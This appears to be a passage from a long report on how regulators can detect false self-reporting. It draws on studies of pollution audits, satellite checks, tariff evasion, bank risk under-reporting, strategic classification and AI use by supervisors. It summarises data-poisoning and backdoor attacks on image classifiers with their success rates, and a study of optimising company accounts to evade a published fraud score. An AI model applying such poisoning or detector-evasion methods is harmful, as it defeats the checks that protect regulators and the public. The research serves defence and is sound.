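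Han and colleagues tested seven attacks, all of which alter features and leave the labels correct. Three are triggerless, meaning that they aim to make the model misjudge one chosen image without any mark on it. The other four are backdoors. The ranges below cover three strengths of alteration:

| Attack | How it works | Success without defence | Success after SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Makes poisons resemble the target inside the network | 15–35% | 0% |
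| Bullseye polytope | Surrounds the target with poisons inside the network | 95–100% | 0% |
| Gradient matching | Makes poisons push the weights towards the desired mistake | 75–100% | 0–5% |
| Narcissus | Optimises a trigger to suggest the attacker's class | 91% | 13% |
| Wicked-BadNets | Puts a fixed trigger on carefully selected images | 90% | 27% |
| Wicked-Blended | Same selection, different trigger | 94% | 46% |
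| Wicked-SIG | Same selection, different trigger | 94% | 34% |

In the triggerless tests on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, at most 2% of the training data, and 35% to 51% of the removed images were clean. This is a good result given that only 1% of the training images were poisoned. A nearest-neighbour defence found between 19 and 219 of the poisons in the same tests.

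The choice of verified clean images mattered more than their number. When Han and colleagues drew them at random, SAGE removed about 1,500 to 2,200 clean images, several times as many as when they took the same number from each class. For a regulator, this suggests verifying a few honest filings from every sector, including the high-risk one.

SAGE was less successful on Tiny ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes, where it found 126 of 250 poisons. This still reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. The network was trained on photographs and all the tests used them, and Han and colleagues warn that the method may do worse on other kinds of data. Before using SAGE, a regulator would need a measure of similarity that works for filings.

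They also did not test what happens if a poisoned record is wrongly verified as clean, or if an attacker designs poisons to evade SAGE. They consider the most serious threat to be an attacker who varies the poisons, because SAGE can find only records that resemble a known case. Some poisoning attacks published in 2026 still worked despite every data filter tested against them.

SAGE would work unusually well on the 500 concealed filings of one parent company. A random audit of 200 filings would find about ten of them, and with a similarity measure that accounts for ownership, the regulator could use those ten to find the other 490. But if 500 unrelated firms each hid one breach in a different way, the regulator could probably learn little about the rest from ten known cases.

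## Checking reports against evidence the reporter does not control

If a parent company hides every breach, its filings will all be consistent, and methods that check only those filings may find nothing wrong. A record from another source can contradict the filings. Hospital bills revealed falls that home health agencies had left out of their assessments, and a video showed what Cruise had omitted from its written crash report.

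A second source is useful if its errors are independent of the reporter's, meaning that among filings with the same true label, a mistake in one source's record doesn't make a mistake in the other's more likely. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that this may hold for advisers who did not communicate, or for methods that use different information. Even an honest auditor's errors aren't independent if the auditor copies figures from the firm's spreadsheet.

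The reporter must also be unable to influence the second source. In China, outside firms run cities' air-monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* found a drop in air pollution around the time a city signed a contract with the firm assigned to run its stations.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors often serve as a second source, but the firms they audit usually choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit of their air and water pollution. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full set of measurements cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Duflo and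 colleagues infer that auditors often skipped measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced "back-checks", typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
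- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for particles in the air, but 59% were over it in the back-checks. The auditors had also reported 73% of plants as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks.

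Plants cutting their pollution only as far as the law requires would not explain why the auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, because the back-checks would then have bunched there too. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the back-checks found, so some clean plants looked dirtier on paper than they were. The auditors may have done this because making up a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring.

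Across all pollutants, the new system closed most of the gap:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

If the back-checks were correct, auditors under the old system recorded at least 65% of violations as compliant (28.8 out of 44.3), compared with at least 14% under the new one. These are minimums because compliant results recorded as violations shrink the difference between the audits and the back-checks.

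Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so some may have cut their pollution for the day. An honest auditor's reading would then be lower than the back-check. This probably explains little of the gap between the two readings, since plants under the new system also knew the dates. Better auditors don't explain the improvement either, because some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one.

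About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations.

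The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. They risked the harshest penalties if reports were accurate. The regulator issued closure notices or disconnected utilities, its harshest measures, in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases below 1.5 times the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests the pay helped, but every plant under the new system got this change at the same time. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the benefits might shrink if the back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

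### Readings from a satellite

Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, checked sulphur dioxide readings from monitors in power-plant chimneys against satellite data, which polluters cannot easily influence. Because neighbouring plants are hard to tell apart in satellite data, they could make the comparison for only 35 relatively isolated plants out of 256. In July 2014, the legal limit fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most regions, and to 50 in highly polluted and populous "key" regions.

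Where the new limit was 200, the plants' readings fell by 32.5% and the satellite's by 20.8%. In the key regions, the plants' readings fell by 51%, but the satellite showed almost no change.

This looks suspicious but may have an innocent explanation. Across all plants, average reported concentrations fell from 89 to 65 in the key regions and from 170 to 102 elsewhere, so the satellite had a smaller absolute change to detect in the key regions. Many plants there also reported exceeding the limit, and only about half of their hourly readings complied after the deadline.

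Official readings can also mislead even when every one is correct. Many US air monitors ran only one day in six, on a schedule the government published in advance. Using satellite data from 2001 to 2013, Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that particle pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored days.

The satellite measures a whole column of air at one moment in mid-morning, while the monitors usually average a full day's pollution at ground level. Zou therefore compared the satellite's readings with each other, so any constant difference between the instruments cancels out. There was no gap near sites that measured every day, and the gap closed after a one-day-in-six monitor shut down. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard.

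Cities were also 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to cut pollution on monitored days. A model trained on these readings would underestimate typical pollution, although nobody had falsified them. Operators may also switch monitors off at convenient times. Mu, Rubin and Zou (*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US monitors and found clusters of apparently strategic shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

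### Two reports of the same shipment

When goods travel from Hong Kong to mainland China, Hong Kong records an export and China records an import. China bases its import tax only on its own record. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared the two totals for each type of product and found that evasion rose by about 3% for every percentage point increase in the tax rate.

The totals could also disagree for honest reasons, such as shipping costs or delays, but there is no obvious reason for those discrepancies to grow with the tax rate. The gap was also larger when closely related products had lower taxes, which suggests that some importers declared their goods as those products. In an earlier version of their paper, Fisman and Wei found that this pattern was stronger in quantities than in values.

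Traders still partly control which records exist. *Outsourcing Tariff Evasion* (2008) found that the share of exports sent to China through Hong Kong rose with the Chinese tariff, although the route had no legal tax advantage.

### What two sources can identify

The calculation is simplest if neither source ever records a breach by a compliant firm. Suppose the regulator in the filings example also receives complaints from workers, which reveal 40% of all breaches, whether or not the reporter concealed them. In the deliberate version, the archive contains 500 breaches, the complaints reveal 400, and 200 appear in both.

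The archive therefore caught 200 of the 400 breaches known from complaints, or 50%. If the two sources are independent, it caught 50% of all breaches, so the total is 500/0.5, or 1,000. In general,

total breaches = (breaches in archive × breaches in complaints) / breaches in both

| | In archive | In complaints | In both | Estimated total | Share caught by archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk sector | 100 | 240 | 40 | 600 | 17% |
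| All other filings | 400 | 160 | 160 | 400 | 100% |
| Total | 500 | 400 | 200 | 1,000 | 50% |

The complaints provide the separate error rates that the archive alone could not. If one parent company made all 500 concealed filings, the archive would hold none of its breaches and the formula would give 0/0. The complaints would still reveal 200 breaches at that company. Data from other firms suggest that complaints catch 40% of breaches, so dividing 200 by 0.4 gives 500.

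Once both sources can also make false accusations, two are no longer enough. Each filing falls into one of four groups, depending on whether both sources, only the first, only the second or neither reports a breach. Since the total is fixed, these groups supply three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, the breach rate π and two error rates for each source. For sources 1 and 2, the share of filings that both report as breaches is

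π(1 − η₊₁)(1 − η₊₂) + (1 − π)η₋₁η₋₂

and many combinations of error rates can produce the same counts. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, explain two ways to get enough information. Two tests in two populations supply six numbers for six unknowns, and three tests in one population supply seven for seven.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* points out that the version with two populations requires their disease rates to differ and each test to have the same error rates in both. Deliberate concealment can easily break the second requirement. If the regulator treats the high-risk sector and all other filings as the two populations, the equations imply that complaints falsely accuse −13% of compliant firms. A negative rate is impossible, so the regulator would at least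 know that an assumption had failed.

### Adding a third source

A third source makes it possible to estimate error rates from agreement alone. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, use the covariance between each pair of sources, which measures how much more often they agree than chance would predict. For independent sources i and j, it equals

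π(1 − π)JᵢJⱼ, where J = 1 − η₊ − η₋

Here J is 1 for a perfect source and 0 for a useless one. The product of source 1's covariances with sources 2 and 3, divided by the covariance between sources 2 and 3, equals π(1 − π)J₁².

Suppose the archive is the random version, with both error rates at 5%. A second source misses 15% of breaches, a third misses 45%, and both wrongly flag 5% of compliant firms. The covariances are 0.0648 for the archive and the second source, 0.0405 for the archive and the third source, and 0.0360 for the second and third sources. Multiplying the archive's two covariances and dividing by the remaining one gives 0.0729.

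The regulator also needs π, which comes from a similar statistic for all three sources together. Here π is 10%, so J₁² is 0.0729/0.09 and J₁ is 0.9. The archive's recorded breach rate of 14% then gives η₋ = 0.14 − 0.10 × 0.9 = 5%, which leaves 5% for η₊. The regulator must assume the sources are better than chance, because the same data would fit if every label meant its opposite.

Estimates without verified records can require a lot of data. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculates that, with two tests in two cattle populations, it would take 50,000 samples to measure a 70% catch rate to within about five percentage points. Counting how many verified cases a test catches would take only about 320 such cases, although finding that many could be expensive if the disease is rare.

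### When the sources share their mistakes

Collusion can make a false archive look complete. Suppose the regulator replaces complaints with reports from auditors who copy from the filings. The auditors report 400 of the archive's 500 breaches and none of the concealed ones. All 400 appear in both sources, so the formula gives a total of 500 breaches and a catch rate of 100% for the archive.

A shared template has the same effect, even without collusion. If the third source in the previous example only repeats the archive's labels, the calculation gives an archive error rate of zero and a breach rate of 14% of filings. The independent source then appears to miss 41% of breaches instead of 15%.

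Even honest sources are dependent if some breaches are easier for both to find. Suppose complaints reveal 20% of breaches in the high-risk sector and 70% elsewhere. The two sources then share 300 breaches, and the formula gives a total of 667 instead of the true 1,000. Separate estimates for the sector and the rest would still be correct, but only because the ease of finding breaches differs between those two groups and not within them.

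Statistical checks may not reveal which sources depend on each other. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. Standard checks flagged that pair in only 10% to 12% of datasets, but wrongly flagged the other two as dependent in 50% to 65%. Analyses that assumed independence typically overestimated the dependent tests' detection rates by about nine percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40.

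*Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) allows for groups of dependent sources but notes that the data generally cannot determine all the error rates in such a model. A regulator is probably better off finding out where each source gets its information and checking some of the records on which all the sources agree.

### Putting the results into training

Noisy labels do not determine the best classifier without outside evidence about error rates, even if the true breach rate is known. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves this for every case except when there are two equally common labels.

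Many breaches can stay unrecorded if a second source is used in the obvious way, to correct the labels it contradicts. In the deliberate version, complaints reveal 200 concealed breaches in the high-risk sector. Correcting them raises the sector's recorded breach rate from 12.5% to 37.5%, which is still too low for the sector model to flag anyone. Of the sector's 500 filings that neither source reports as a breach, 300 are breaches.

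The regulator can use the catch rates to estimate that each of the sector's filings labelled "compliant" has a 60% probability of being a breach, and replace the label with that probability. The average for the sector is then 75%, the true rate, and the model flags the sector.

The regulator could also keep the original labels and use separate error rates for each reporter or auditor in forward correction. Estimates based on few checks per auditor would again be unstable, so the regulator could pool auditors who work under similar incentives, for example by grouping those in the old Gujarat system separately from those in the new one.

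Giving less weight to unreliable reporters can help when other firms supply honest examples of the same kind. But reducing the weight of every filing in the high-risk sector equally would leave its recorded breach rate at 12.5%. For the model to flag the sector, the regulator would have to reduce the weight of only the "compliant" labels, to less than one seventh of its original value.

### What a discrepancy proves about intent

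When a report disagrees with a second source, the report may still be correct, because the two may have measured different things or the second source may be wrong. In Lewis and Torgerson's example, a positive result on a cattle tuberculosis test had only about a 20% chance of being right in a district where the disease is rare. In Gujarat, a plant's pollution could also change in the ten days between an audit and a back-check.

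A pattern of discrepancies can be stronger evidence of intent if it follows the reporter's interests. Random mistakes would not normally grow with import taxes or become rarer when a central fund pays the auditor. But this evidence concerns groups, so it cannot show that any particular importer or auditor lied, and it may not show who was responsible. A false reading in Gujarat could come from an auditor saving the cost of a laboratory test or from a plant buying a favourable report.

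Proving that a particular reporter misreported deliberately usually requires evidence of what that reporter knew. The video proved that Cruise's written account was incomplete, but the company's admission established its intent. Sigma Broking's incorrect set-up produced a far larger number of inaccurate reports, but that number alone is not evidence of motive.

The corrected label is the same whether the original error was deliberate or accidental, but the cause matters when the regulator decides which other records to check. A software fault may affect every report from the same system, while a dishonest reporter may falsify only the few that would lead to a penalty.

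## How incentives shape false reporting

A dishonest reporter chooses which records to falsify, so a regulator can partly predict the errors in its archive from what each reporter stands to gain. In the economic theory of crime that Gary Becker proposed in 1968, a false report pays when

gain > audit probability × detection probability × penalty

Suppose a firm gains 1 million by hiding a breach. The regulator audits 5% of filings, and each audit has a 60% chance of finding a hidden breach, so the regulator catches 3% of such lies. The penalty must then exceed 1 million/0.03, or about 33 million, to deter the firm. If the firm also has to give back the 1 million when caught, a penalty of about 32.3 million is enough.

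Many firms could not pay a fine large enough to deter false reporting. If a false report has a 3% chance of being punished, a firm with $10 million in assets expects to profit from any lie worth more than $300,000, because it cannot lose more than its assets. At the same odds, the $500,000 fine that Cruise agreed to pay for its false crash report would, on its own, deter only lies worth less than $15,000.

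The theory predicts that firms with a lot to hide and little to lose, such as those close to bankruptcy, will lie most. Nearly all their errors should be in their favor. Lying should also become more common when money is scarce, because the gain is immediate and any penalty comes later.

### When compliance costs less than lying

A firm can also avoid trouble by complying, which affects whether lying is worthwhile. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whose score is one point too low and who values the loan at 1. Earning a credential would add the missing point at a cost of 0.6, while overstating assets would add it at a cost of 0.2. If the lender detects the lie, the applicant loses the loan and pays a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2.

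With a 5% chance of detection, the lie is expected to cost 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the applicant lies. With a 40% chance, the expected cost is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The two options cost the same when the chance of detection is 20%. The lender therefore has to outweigh only the 0.4 that the applicant saves by lying instead of earning the credential, which is less than the full value of the loan.

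Liars are deterred only by the expected penalty, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. A 3% chance of paying 33 million therefore deters lying as much as a 30% chance of paying 3.3 million. But audits sometimes accuse honest firms, and each wrongly accused firm would pay ten times as much under the first policy. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a decision-maker who does not bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little detection, while one who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more detection. They also find that the best amount of auditing is just enough to deter lying, since any more adds false accusations without preventing further lies.

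### Banks that understate their risk

Bank regulation offers a test of the prediction about timing. Large banks report a value-at-risk (VaR), the daily trading loss they expect to exceed on only one day in 100. Regulators scale this figure up to ten days and multiply it by three to set the capital a bank must hold against trading losses. A bank that reports a low VaR can therefore hold less capital immediately.

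The penalty comes later, through exceptions, which are days when the loss exceeds the reported VaR. A bank with five or more exceptions in a year faces extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier, which reaches four at ten exceptions. This increase is a weak deterrent by itself. If a bank understates its VaR by 25% and gets the highest multiplier, it must hold 4 × 0.75 = 3 times its true VaR, the same as an honest bank. The regulator can also stop a bank from using its own risk model, but only in extreme cases.

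Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, so honest banks should all have exceptions on about 1% of days, or 0.63 per quarter. The average was 0.54. But when a bank's equity (the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders) was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, the bank had 1.17 more exceptions that quarter. This estimate controls for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them. With some further assumptions, it implies that such a bank understated its VaR by about 20%.

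Bad luck or poor modelling could produce the same pattern. Banks that were unprepared for the 2008 crisis might have lost equity just as their risk models failed. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the point where extra scrutiny begins. Banks with three or fewer exceptions in the previous three quarters could still expect to avoid it, while banks with four to eight expected it anyway and so had less to gain from under-reporting. The first group averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter and the second averaged 2.38.

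They argue that the quality of a bank's model would not change so sharply at that point. This is suggestive, but the second group contained only 24 observations, and a bank with a poor model would also tend to have many exceptions in consecutive periods. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) provides independent support from loan syndicates, in which several banks lend to the same borrower. Within these syndicates, banks with less capital reported lower risk.

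The reporting errors also changed over time. Banks averaged 0.09 exceptions per quarter from 2002 to 2006, so they were overstating their risk, but they averaged 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. In the quarter after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a one-standard-deviation drop in equity went with 4.35 more exceptions instead of about one. A monitoring model trained on the earlier years would have treated reported VaR as an overestimate of risk when it was least reliable.

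### Reporters who respond to the model

Firms can respond to a monitoring model much as banks respond to a capital formula. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game in which Jury publishes a classifier and Contestant then decides whether to change the features that Jury will see. Contestant gets 1 if Jury accepts and −1 if Jury rejects, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worthwhile if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to be correct for Contestant's original features.

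Suppose firms with true scores above 60 are compliant, passing is worth 2 to a firm, and inflating a score by 10 points costs it 1. If the regulator passes every firm that reports at least 60, any firm with a true score above 40 can pass at a profit. If the regulator raises the cut-off to 80, only firms with true scores above 60 can do this, so only compliant firms pass. But compliant firms with true scores below 80 now have to inflate their scores or fail.

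Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal classifier when costs are separable, meaning that the cost of a change depends on one number for Contestant's starting point and another for the end point. For more general costs, finding one is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that in some cases no fast algorithm can find even a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, unless two classes of problems are the same. Most computer scientists believe these classes are different.

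Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when spammers changed their reviews only a little and the assumed costs were partly wrong. However, the method learns from truthful examples, which a regulator may not have. In the example above, all compliant firms with true scores between 60 and 80 would report exactly 80 once the regulator published the higher cut-off. A regulator that retrained the classifier on those filings could no longer tell a true score of 62 from one of 78.

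If a regulator can only adjust the classifier, it has to reduce the weight of any feature that is easy to fake, even if it is informative about honest firms. With audits, the regulator can keep the feature and make faking it riskier. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best uniform audit rate can still leave some lying, because deterring the firms with the least to lose would cost too much. They assume that an audit is as likely to catch a small lie as a large one, which is probably not true of most inspections.

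### Estimates that reward honesty

Another approach is to choose a method that gives reporters no reason to lie. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, study "strategic noise", which falls between random errors and those of an attacker who wants to ruin the model. Each reporter wants the model's estimate for it to be close to the reporter's true value, and will lie if that helps. A method is strategyproof if no reporter can do better by lying, whatever the others report.

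Suppose five firms have true values of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18, so the mean and the median are both 14. If the last firm wants an estimate of 18, it can report 38, which moves the mean to 18. Reporting 100 would move the mean to 30.4, which is further from 18 than 14 is. If the estimate is the median, the firm cannot gain by lying, because any report of 14 or more leaves the median at 14 and a lower report moves it further from 18. The firms at 16 and 18 cannot gain by lying together either.

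The same idea works for a model that predicts a value from several features. Ordinary regression, like the mean, minimises the sum of squared errors. Minimising the sum of absolute errors, as the median does, is strategyproof even against groups, given a suitable rule for breaking ties. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory experiment in which people misreported more under ordinary regression than under a strategyproof method.

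Strategyproof methods, under which no site can gain by misreporting, can be less accurate than methods that simply minimize error. Taking the median is one such method. If 51 of 100 sites have an injury rate of 0 and the other 49 have a rate of 10, the median is 0 and its total squared error is 4,900. The mean is 4.9, and its error is 2,499, about half as much. Huang and colleagues prove that for a model with d adjustable coefficients, a strategyproof method can keep the squared error within d + 1 times the minimum, and that no strategyproof method can guarantee a lower multiple without making random choices. With ten coefficients, the error could be up to 11 times the minimum.

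The method minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, giving more weight to records whose predictions the model can change most easily. The weights depend only on public features, so a reporter cannot alter them by lying about the label. A method that chooses some reports at random and fits them exactly can reduce the worst-case factor to below 2, but only if each reporter wants to minimise the expected absolute error of its own prediction. If reporters care about squared error, choosing at random does not improve on the factor of d + 1.

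These guarantees depend on what reporters want. The fashion chain Zara used shipment requests from its store managers to forecast demand, and they often inflated these when popular items were scarce. A manager might still prefer a forecast that matched the store's true demand, but a regulated firm usually wants to look as safe as possible, whatever the truth. If the firm at 18 wants a lower industry benchmark, it can report 0, which moves the median from 14 to 12. If the firms at 14, 16 and 18 all report 0, the median becomes 0.

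The proofs also assume that each reporter supplies one label and that the features are public facts. But many firms report their own features, and a parent company may file hundreds of reports. The guarantee covers only the estimate, not how the regulator uses it. If the regulator inspects every firm that reports more than the median, the firm at 18 can avoid an inspection by reporting 13, even though the median is a strategyproof estimate.

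### Beating a published fraud score

A firm that wants to attract investors may need to look both profitable and honest. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, Raff, Kukla and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a firm could do both. In their threat model, a struggling company wants to raise its reported earnings per share while lowering its M-score, a widely used fraud score with a published formula. The company knows both formulas and can change each basic item in its accounts by up to a fixed percentage, but the accounts must still balance. Accountants and a lawyer helped draw up the list of allowed changes.

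The data came from 402 companies with confirmed frauds and covered 979 yearly filings. When the optimiser pursued only one goal, the other usually got worse, so it met both in at most 13% of years. The new method concentrates at each step on whichever goal is doing worse:

| Largest allowed change to an item | Years in which both goals succeeded | Average change in earnings per share | Average change in fraud score |
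|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | +33% | −9% |
| 10% | 61% | +43% | −12% |
| 20% | 66% | +52% | −14% |
| 40% | 64% | +58% | −16% |

The paper's abstract makes a stronger claim, that a company could inflate its earnings by 100% to 200% in about half of cases. If so, the average gain would be at least 50% unless earnings fell in the other filings, but with a 5% limit it was only 33%. The averages are lower because many filings hardly changed, while a second group often gained up to 200%. The abstract seems to combine the success rate for all filings with the gains of this second group. The paper's conclusion says "as much as 200%", which fits the table better.

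Raff and colleagues also calculate percentage changes in an unusual way, dividing each change by the average size of the old and new values. Doubling a company's earnings counts as a 67% change, and tripling them counts as 100%. Any change from a loss to a profit counts as 200%, even from a loss of one cent per share to a profit of one cent.

The simulation counted any reduction in a company's M-score as a success, even if the score stayed above −1.78, the threshold for suspected manipulation. A fall from −1.00 to −1.17 would qualify, although the filing would still look suspicious. The simulation also left out auditors, who might notice the false entries.

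### What happens when the score is retrained

The M-score's formula stayed fixed during the experiment, so this was evasion rather than data poisoning. The damage could still spread to the next model, because filings that escape inspection enter the archive as compliant. In the example of 10,000 filings, suppose a published score would flag exactly the high-risk sector's 600 breaches if firms reported honestly. The firms behind 500 of those breaches then adjust their figures to score below the cut-off, which produces the deliberate version of the dataset.

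In this archive, the old score looks perfect for the sector because every filing above the cut-off is labelled "breach" and every filing below it, including the 500 hidden breaches, is labelled "compliant". A new model trained on these labels would learn to copy the old score and miss the same kinds of breach.

Random inspections below the cut-off would reveal the problem. The regulator could then train a model to recognise the adjusted filings, but reporters who learned about the new model could adjust their figures again.

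### Ranking reporters by their willingness to game

A regulator might make more progress by asking which reporters game the system most. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this in *Who's Gaming the System?*, using Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, as their main example. Under a published payment model, the government pays private insurers more for patients with certain diagnoses. Some insurers report diagnoses that patients do not have, and Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year.

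In their model, each insurer chooses the diagnosis rate that maximises

payment − λ × cost of exaggeration

where λ measures the insurer's reluctance to game. If the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, the best choice is to exaggerate by 1/(2λ). An insurer with a λ of 10 adds 5 percentage points to its true rate, while one with a λ of 30 adds 1.7.

| | True diagnosis rate | λ | Reported rate | Rate it would report for the second insurer's patients |
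|---|---|---|---|---|
| First insurer | 5% | 10 | 10% | 17% |
| Second insurer | 12% | 30 | 13.7% | 13.7% |

The second insurer reports more diagnoses, but the first one exaggerates more. The government cannot work out λ from the reported rates, because it doesn't know the true ones. It can still rank the insurers if it can estimate what each would report for the same patients, as in the last column. Chang and colleagues estimate this by comparing different insurers' reports on patients with similar recorded characteristics.

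The comparison is causal because it estimates how a patient's reported diagnosis would change if the patient switched insurers. It requires conditional exchangeability, meaning that patients with the same recorded characteristics do not differ in other relevant ways between insurers. If one insurer attracts sicker patients and the records do not show it, an honest insurer will appear to be gaming. The method also assumes that the recorded characteristics are accurate, that all insurers face the same payments and the same kind of costs, and that any remaining difference in reported diagnoses comes from gaming. An insurer whose doctors are better at finding diabetes would therefore also rank as a gamer.

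On artificial data with 20 reporters and large differences between their patients, seven audits chosen by the best version of the causal method found an average of 86% of the five worst offenders. A standard method that flags unusual records found 52%. Ranking reporters by their reported rates did worse than choosing at random when the differences were largest. When patients did not differ systematically, flagging unusual records did slightly better than the causal method.

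The real data provide weaker evidence. Chang and colleagues could not get records from private insurers, so they ranked US states by diabetes diagnoses among 37,893 Medicare patients and compared the ranking with 104 facts about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved a larger share of for-profit providers, which fits the suspicion that for-profit providers game their reporting more. But only one of the five was statistically significant at the 5% level, and about five of 104 comparisons would reach that level by chance. A regulator could use such a ranking to choose whom to audit, but not as proof of misreporting.

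### Publishing the model or keeping it secret

Keeping a model secret makes it harder to game, but the secrecy may not last. Hardt and colleagues point out that details can leak and outsiders can often infer a classifier from its decisions. A parent company could vary the filings of its many subsidiaries and see which ones attract an inspection. The law may also require the regulator to publish the model.

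Raff and colleagues provide some evidence on how much secrecy helps. They checked whether filings adjusted to lower the M-score also lowered a second fraud score whose formula the optimiser was not given. The second score fell in 53% to 56% of years, little better than chance. The optimiser raised earnings and lowered both scores in 27% to 37% of years, compared with 43% to 63% when it was given both formulas, so hiding one formula prevented over a third of the successes. Secrecy helped more in the bank-fraud simulation by Paladini and colleagues, where the bank detected most attacks unless the attacker had full knowledge of its detector.

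These are simulations, and neither compares real firms under a published model and a secret one. They also measure only the harm from gaming. Publishing a model also lets honest firms see what the regulator expects and challenge a mistaken score, and it can encourage real improvements. The loan applicant in the earlier example would earn the credential only if the lender had made clear that it counted.

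A regulator can publish some details of its enforcement and keep others secret. Audits deter lying only if firms know that audits are likely and penalties are serious, so the regulator has good reason to publish the audit rate and the penalties. It could also explain which facts the model uses while keeping the exact weights secret. Inspection dates should stay secret too, since pollution near part-time US air monitors was higher on days when firms could know that the monitors were not measuring. For random audits, the regulator can safely publish the whole selection rule as long as it keeps the draw secret, because a firm cannot change its chance of selection by altering its filing.

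## Building and testing a monitoring model

Many financial supervisors now use software to handle firms' reports, but few rely heavily on AI. Of 33 supervisory institutions surveyed in 2025, 21 used supervisory technology, nearly all of them to collect and validate data, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors widely use suptech tools for data collection and validation*. Only two in ten regulators reported advanced AI adoption in a survey covered in Reuters' *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

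### What supervisors run today

The US tax agency, the IRS, uses a model to find individual tax returns that may break the rules, according to its inspector general's report *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (TIGTA, 2025). The model, which replaced a manual process, learns how the lines of a return usually relate to each other. It uses every individual return for the year except those suspected of identity theft. A second model, which selects individual returns for audit, was still a pilot in May 2025.

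Both models learn from current returns instead of past audit results, so false "compliant" labels cannot affect them, although false features in the returns still can. If most restaurants leave out a tenth of their cash sales, the models learn that sales are normally that low. An honest restaurant would then seem to have unusually high sales for what it spends on food.

TIGTA recommended using audit results to improve the models, and the IRS agreed. The models would then draw on auditors' findings, but only for returns already chosen for audit.

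Outsiders cannot easily tell which systems are in use. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the congressional audit office, the IRS listed 126 AI projects in June 2025, including 43 for tax compliance and fraud. Of the 126 projects, 77 were still in development, and the list did not include several AI tools that help build criminal cases.

The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, and a group of national authorities have built and tested AI models that look for market abuse, as a proof of concept. They have not yet decided whether to adopt the models, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026). The report also counts over 400 national technology projects, some of them unfinished.

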